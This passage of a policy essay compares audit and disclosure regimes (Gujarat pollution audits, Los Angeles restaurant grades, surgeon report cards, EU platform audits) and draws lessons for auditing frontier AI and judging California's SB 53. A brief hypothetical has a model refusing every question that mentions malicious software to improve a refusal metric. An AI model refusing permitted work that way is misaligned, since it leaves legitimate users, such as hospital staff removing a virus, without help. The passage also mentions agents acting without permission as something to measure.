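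The audits still revealed faults. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined the 19 first-round reports and found significant discrepancies in how platforms carried out their duty to publish information, which supports the case for audits. In the second round, 43 percent of the reports contained a negative opinion on whether a platform promptly told users what it had decided about content they reported and how to challenge the decision. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service, so auditors did not become more lenient with every service.

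European officials have also forced some changes. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over misleading verification badges and poor information about advertising, and TikTok promised a public archive of its advertisements. But the Commission bases fines on its own investigations, and Albert questions how seriously it takes the audits. The public evidence doesn't show whether the audits contributed to these changes, or whether European users now come across fewer scams.

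### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that auditing can reduce harm comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the regulator. On paper, the system had safeguards: auditors needed a certificate, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

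By 2009 the regulator considered the reports useless. Plants could buy one for as little as 10,000 rupees (around $200), less than it cost to take the measurements, and some auditors had evidently not taken them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on an experiment with 473 plants. They chose about half at random to stay under the old system. For the rest, they changed four things:

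- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly double the usual price and enough to cover the work;
- engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditor's measurements, typically about ten days later;
- in the second year, auditors whose figures matched the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and many of these were just below it. The changes reduced the share of readings that were false in this way by 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so hiring better people does not fully explain the improvement.

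The researchers then measured pollution themselves, about six months after the last audits. Plants under the new system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved the most. Their owners had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, including closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for plants far above the limit.

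This experiment measured whether reports became more accurate and factories became cleaner, but not whether people's health improved. The random selection of plants makes it very unlikely that something else caused the difference. The reports went to the regulator and the plant, so the public played no part. Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they cannot say which mattered most, and they warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

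### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For many years, the standard example of successful public disclosure was Los Angeles County's restaurant grades. In January 1998, after a television report on dirty kitchens, the county began grading restaurants A, B or C based on hygiene inspections. Restaurants in much of the county had to display the grade on a card in the window.

In a 2003 article, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. They reported that restaurant inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. The disclosed information was a single letter grade, which customers saw as they chose where to eat.

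In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader showed that the fall in illness in Los Angeles could not be attributed to restaurant hygiene grades. They used more complete hospital data and added data on illnesses that doctors must report to the state. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the grades began. As the outbreak ended, illness fell in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California, which made the grades appear to be the cause.

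In its most telling test, the reanalysis applied the original method to other Southern California counties that had not changed how they graded restaurants. Illness had apparently fallen there by about as much. This doesn't prove that grades are useless or settle whether restaurants became cleaner. But customers and businesses can both respond to disclosure without a detectable effect on the harm it was meant to prevent.

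### Report cards for heart surgeons

Disclosure can also make things worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's and surgeon's death rates for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that restores blood flow to the heart. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but no adjustment accounts for everything a surgeon can see.

A surgeon can lower a published death rate by operating better or by turning away the patients most likely to die. A hypothetical surgeon has 90 ordinary patients and 10 very sick ones. Of the ordinary patients, 1 percent die after surgery. Of the very sick patients, 20 percent die with surgery and 40 percent die without it.

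| | Operates on all 100 | Turns away the ten sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths after surgery | 0.9 + 2 = 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Published death rate, before adjustment | 2.9% | 1% |
| Expected deaths among all 100 patients | 2.9 | 0.9 + 4 = 4.9 |

The surgeon's record looks nearly three times better, while two more people die.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite used records of elderly patients from 1987 to 1994 to check whether surgeons were turning patients away. They compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states, and followed every patient who had a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated. Surgeons don't control who has a heart attack, so this group includes the patients they turned away.

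"Is More Information Better?" (2003) concluded that public report cards on cardiac surgery in New York and Pennsylvania had led surgeons and hospitals to select healthier patients for surgery. The cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals. Overall, however, the paper found that in the short run treatment became more expensive and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest.

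An earlier study by Eric Peterson and colleagues, published in 1998, was more favourable. It found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33 percent among New York's elderly patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 percent nationally. It also found that elderly heart attack patients in New York had become more likely to get the operation. But patient selection distorts the death rate among people who had surgery, so Dranove's study is the better guide to the total effect.

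In a survey of Pennsylvania heart specialists that Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein published in 1996, 63 percent of surgeons said the report cards made them less willing to operate on severely ill patients. They were protecting themselves against how readers might use the figures, but 87 percent of the cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said the figures had little or no influence on their referrals.

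| Evidence | Comparison | How far the process demonstrably got | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and Buolamwini | Three named companies before and after; two others tested once | Companies changed their products | No earlier scores for the other two |
| New York hiring audits | None | Some employers published audits, and some dropped the tools | Employers decide whether the law applies |
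| Digital Services Act audits | First year against second | Auditors found and published faults | New services, changed auditors and missing opinions |
| Duflo and colleagues | Random selection among 473 plants | Pollution fell | Four changes at once |
| Los Angeles grades | Los Angeles against the rest of California | Scores rose and customers responded | A salmonella outbreak distorted the illness figures |
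| Surgeons' report cards | Two states against the others | Surgeons responded, and patients' health got worse | Short-run results only |

### What transfers to frontier AI

Of the findings from Gujarat, the one about who pays the auditor probably applies best to AI, because auditors in any industry can be tempted to please a client. Gujarat's original rules were in some ways stricter than those in Illinois, which neither certifies auditors nor limits how long they can serve one client. The Gujarat rules still failed until someone other than the audited company chose the auditor, paid enough for the work and checked the results.

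A central fund for AI audits would be cheap. Yearly audits of the six companies that signed the White House accord would cost $3.6 million a year at $600,000 each, the top of Brundage's rough range for a limited audit. Re-checking one audit in five would leave most of the six unchecked each year, so repeating a random fifth of the tests in every audit would make more sense. Brundage and colleagues suggest a less direct approach, in which AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of audit quality.

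An AI system is easier to re-check than a factory in one respect. A factory's pollution varies from day to day, so two honest testers can get different results. An AI developer can store an exact copy of the model, its instructions and its filters, so a second tester can examine the same system weeks later. The tester would need to verify that the stored copy is the one customers used.

Gujarat's regulator also had stronger penalties. An accurate report could lead to a plant losing its electricity, which is a much greater threat than a $1 million penalty is to a large AI developer. The European Commission's powers are closer to those of Gujarat's regulator than any American state's are, because it can order a developer to withdraw a model. Better audits under a law with weak penalties might therefore make reports more honest without changing conduct much.

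The small number of frontier developers makes it hard to test audits by randomly assigning them to companies. There are only 20 ways to choose which three of six companies are audited, so even if audits had no effect, there would be a one in 20 chance that all three audited companies turned out safer than all three unaudited ones. Researchers could instead choose at random which safeguards within each company an auditor examines first, and compare how often the examined and unexamined ones fail six months later. This would give them many more comparisons, but it would understate the benefit of audits if engineers applied what they learned from one safeguard to the others.

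AI also changes too fast for a simple comparison over time. A textile factory probably has much the same boiler a year later, but a developer will have replaced its model. The new model may be safer because of better training unrelated to the audit, or more dangerous because it can do more.

Severe harms from AI are rare, whereas factories pollute every day and an engineer can measure the pollution in one visit. A study of frontier audits would therefore have to measure something more frequent, such as how many weaknesses the developer fixed or how many attacks got past its safeguards. That could show whether audits change what developers do, but not whether those changes prevent catastrophes. That would remain an assumption, like the expectation that cleaner restaurants would reduce hospital admissions.

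The lack of an agreed measure of safety makes it harder for customers to judge developers, but agreeing on a bad measure could be worse. If customers judged developers by the share of requests for malicious software that their models refuse, a developer could raise its score by refusing every question that mentions malicious software. Hospital staff trying to remove a virus from their computers would get no help. Also publishing the share of legitimate requests that a model refuses would reveal this.

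### Why incident counts cannot settle the matter

Comparing the number of AI incidents before and after California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026 is not a reliable way to judge the law. Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as AI improves, so the total could rise even if the law is helping. For the same reason, the attack on Hugging Face six months after the law took effect does not by itself show that the law failed.

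These invented figures show how misleading a count can be:

| | Year before the law | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done by AI | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Serious failures per billion tasks | 1,000 | 500 |
| Serious failures | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Share that the public learns about | 2% | 10% |
| Known incidents | 20 | 150 |

The number of known incidents is more than seven times higher, even though the risk per task has halved, because people use AI more and a reporting law reveals more failures. The number of people harmed has also risen, but without the improvement there would have been 3,000 failures instead of 1,500.

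Reported incidents can also fall while actual failures rise. A developer can report only the incidents it discovers, so one that looks less carefully will have fewer to report. If failures rose from 1,000 to 1,500 in a year, but the share that became known fell from 2 percent to 1 percent, the public would learn of 15 incidents instead of 20.

Even with a correct count of every failure, researchers would still have to show that the law caused the change. Leading developers sell the same models across the United States, so researchers cannot compare California with an unaffected state, as they could compare Los Angeles with unaffected counties around it. The European Code of Practice, lawsuits, customers' demands and better training methods also affected the same companies at about the same time.

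California's first public report on incidents, due in January 2027, won't show whether the state's law reduced harm. It will have no comparable figures from before the law, because developers had no duty to report incidents then. Databases built from news stories go back further, but they include only what journalists notice and what companies choose to announce.

Catastrophes are too rare for counting them to show whether disclosure and audits reduce harm. A first year without a catastrophe under SB 53 would be little evidence that the law works, because almost anyone would expect the same without it.

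The timing of new rules can also make them look more effective than they are. Governments and companies often adopt rules just after something has gone badly wrong, as the White House and six companies did with their accord in September 2026. If there is no attack like the one on Hugging Face in 2027, the accord will seem to have worked, even if the July attack was a one-off. The salmonella outbreak made the Los Angeles restaurant grades look more effective in the same way.

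Incident counts are more useful when the method of finding incidents stays the same. An outside auditor could draw a random sample of 10,000 tasks from each developer's logs every three months and record how many involved an AI agent doing something it had no permission to do. A fall from 30 to 15 would mean that agents were doing this less often, regardless of customer growth or press coverage. It would not show whether SB 53, an audit or a better model caused the change.
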